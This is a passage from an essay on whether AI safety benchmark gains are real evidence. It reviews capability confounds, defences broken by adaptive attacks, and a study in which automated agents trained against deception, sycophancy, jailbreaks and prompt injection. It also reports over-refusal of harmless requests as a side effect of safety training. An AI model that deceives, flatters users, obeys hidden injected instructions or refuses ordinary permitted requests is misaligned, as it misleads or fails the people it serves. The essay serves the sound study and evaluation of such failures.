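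Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks scored by an AI judge resembled each other more than benchmarks measuring the same concept did. A training method that happens to produce outputs that AI judges rate highly could therefore raise scores on several safety benchmarks at once.

For agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, safety is less clearly linked to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests agents' inclination toward dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had treated the same leaderboard as an alignment benchmark, so researchers don't agree on which scores measure safety.

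Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. The main score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69, better than five of the 21 models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

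The F1 scores had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge. When Wang and colleagues looked only at how often models recognised safe records, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 in their first nine models. Two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, which they took for a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18. Studies of a few models can easily make a safety benchmark look either independent of capability or mostly determined by it.

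AgentHarm, another of the four, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-worst score on a test of graduate-level science. It may have refused more often than the others, or it may have been too weak to complete the tasks.

Benchmarks that don't track capability don't necessarily measure a single property called safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' code and data and found that many of these benchmarks had very low correlations with each other. The exception was a group of three jailbreak tests, which use disguised prompts to get past a model's refusals.

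### Defences that failed under stronger tests

Researchers have been checking each other's safety gains longest in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. A tiny change to a photograph, for example, can make an image classifier mislabel it. A paper on a defence typically reports the classifier's accuracy on altered images.

That figure depends on who chose the alterations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends adaptive attacks, which testers design after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. It compares a final adaptive attack to a final check on test data. If researchers then change the defence, they need a new attack that takes the change into account.

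*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 defences from then-recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. All 13 lost much of their claimed accuracy, and most gave no added protection. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists two earlier studies with similar results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025), the most recent large study of this kind, examines defences for language models.

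| Year of the re-examination | Defences examined | Defences that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 methods for detecting altered inputs | 10 |
| 2018 | 9 defences accepted at ICLR | 7 |
| 2020 | 13 defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 13 |
| 2025 | 12 defences for language models | 12 |

These figures don't show that nearly every defence fails. Tramèr and colleagues, for instance, chose defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random. But they reported on every defence they picked, and conference reviewers had accepted all of them. Some other defences have resisted attacks better. Training a model on altered inputs still helps, though it works less well for large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Other methods have a mathematical guarantee, but usually only against very small changes to the input.

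Researchers had already tried to fix this by raising their standards. In 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, offered advice to authors and reviewers because most defence papers "are quickly shown to be incorrect". Almost no defence papers included an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues found that the tests in the 13 papers they examined were still too weak, and many of those papers had reused a test designed for an earlier defence. Better tools already existed, but no single test would have exposed all 13 defences, so people had to study each one closely.

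Schaeffer and colleagues argued that reviewers have too little time to find deep flaws. A weak adaptive test is a good example, because a reviewer can easily see that a paper includes an adaptive test, but not whether the authors tried hard enough to break their own method.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, a position paper from February 2025, counted more than 50 published defences that later studies had overcome. It predicted that such studies would be rarer for language models, because they take more resources and researchers have little incentive to do them. Within the year, Nasr and colleagues carried out a large study of 12 defences. The original papers on most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but in the new tests more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of them. Nasr and colleagues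 argue that such tests need considerable resources, which may still deter smaller groups.

Even a modest change to a test can alter its results. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi and Razavi-Far, 2026) compared defences on a fixed benchmark and against an attacker who could try ten times. The extra attempts raised the attacker's success rate by 8 to 40 percentage points. On one of the two models, the fixed benchmark also ranked two defences in the wrong order. Hardt defends benchmarks on the grounds that their rankings hold even when their scores don't, and this is a small piece of evidence that safety benchmarks can get both the scores and the rankings wrong.

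Repeated attempts would also matter for the refusal training in the earlier example, which cut harmful answers from 10% to 4%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get at least one harmful answer 34% of the time (1 − 0.96¹⁰), compared with 65% without the training. The training would still help, but a company that took 4% as the risk from a persistent user would greatly underestimate it.

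Bayoumi and Razavi-Far's own defence did best on both models. It also raised their refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points, and the persistent attacker still succeeded on up to 45% of the harmful behaviours tested.

### Improving several benchmarks at once

Despite the many failed defences, a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is good evidence that pursuing benchmark scores can make models safer. AI agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and made-up claims. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a small open model and using the scores to plan the next attempt.

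The agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. A rise from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 70% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, while one that closed 20% on all three would score 20%. They hid the test questions from the agents, along with all of another benchmark for each failure. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

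The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. An AI auditor also invented new situations and talked to the model for up to five turns. The trained models behaved better for almost every failure and conversation length. Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark to decide which method to audit, so the audit is the more independent test. However, a Claude model served as both auditor and judge.

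When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains mostly didn't carry over to other benchmarks. On prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark the agents had worked on. On two benchmarks they hadn't seen, it closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%. Three larger runs on jailbreaks had similar results. This may be the study's most important finding for reviewers, because many safety papers rely on a single benchmark.

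The audits also suggest that a method with record benchmark results may make a model no safer than an average method does. On deception, where lower audit scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10. A method near the bottom of the agents' leaderboard scored 8.1, although it had improved the benchmarks slightly. A method from the middle scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. Results for prompt injection were similar, except that even the worst method helped a little. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures and treat the pattern as a question for further study.

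For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical safety proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers never saw any results and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' best method was also chosen from about 150 attempts, so luck probably helped. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison. They also gave some agents a human idea to start from, which made no clear difference.

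Some of the safety gains may have made the models worse at following instructions. Instruction following declined for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. The capability check didn't flag these drops because it used only 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, too few to reliably detect a loss of less than about 11 to 13 points. In a separate run on a larger model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 on a combined measure of ten failures. Another scored 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had begun refusing too many harmless requests.

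The study covers only failures that somebody had already defined and turned into a test. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Conceptual researchers often work on those failures.

### Checks by other researchers

When a team runs its own hidden tests and audits, readers still have to trust the team. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked a pilot sample of ten alignment papers for signs that anyone else had tested their main claims. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result.

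With a sample of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 27.8%. Navaie coded all the papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed, and a larger study with two coders is under way. The measure is also strict, because a new paper can't cite a replication that hasn't happened yet. Other researchers may since have confirmed or refuted some of the ten papers' results. The pilot is therefore better evidence about what readers can learn from a paper when it appears than about how often anyone later checks its results.

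Four of the ten papers reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were about red-teaming or robustness, where such tests are the subject of the work. The other six, on human feedback or interpretability, reported none. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations, so admitting uncertainty is common, but a company can't tell from such an admission whether a method will work.

### When a gain is good evidence

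To show that its chatbot really is safer, the refusal-training team should first test the finished chatbot on harmful requests from a different source, preferably in a different format, such as a long conversation instead of a single question. The team must not use those requests to choose between versions. If it adjusts the training after seeing the results, it needs a new set of requests.

Next, people who understand the training, preferably from outside the team, should try to defeat it. They should have several attempts at each request and enough time to learn from their failures. The paper should say how much effort they spent, because finding no successful attacks in an afternoon is weak evidence of safety. Such testing matters most when the danger comes from someone trying to cause harm. For problems that arise without an attacker, such as made-up claims in summaries, testing on a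 wide range of new documents may be more useful.

The team also has to separate the gain from general capability. If it compares the same model before and after training, a stronger model can't be the explanation. It should then check that the chatbot hasn't become safer only by becoming less useful, which means testing harmless requests as well as knowledge and reasoning. These tests need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 67% on a capability benchmark, at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about

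(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.03² ≈ 3,700

questions for each version of the model. It would need fewer if it compared the two versions' answers question by question.

A paper that introduces a benchmark for comparing different models should report how strongly the benchmark's scores correlate with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend. Wang and colleagues' experience suggests calculating this correlation across far more than seven models and recalculating it as new ones appear.

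A method can pass all these tests without having the best score on any benchmark. If its harmful-answer rate is 5% on the original list and 8% after a serious attempt to break it, a company can use those figures to plan. A rival method that scores 4% on the original list but has not been tested in any other way might be better or much worse.
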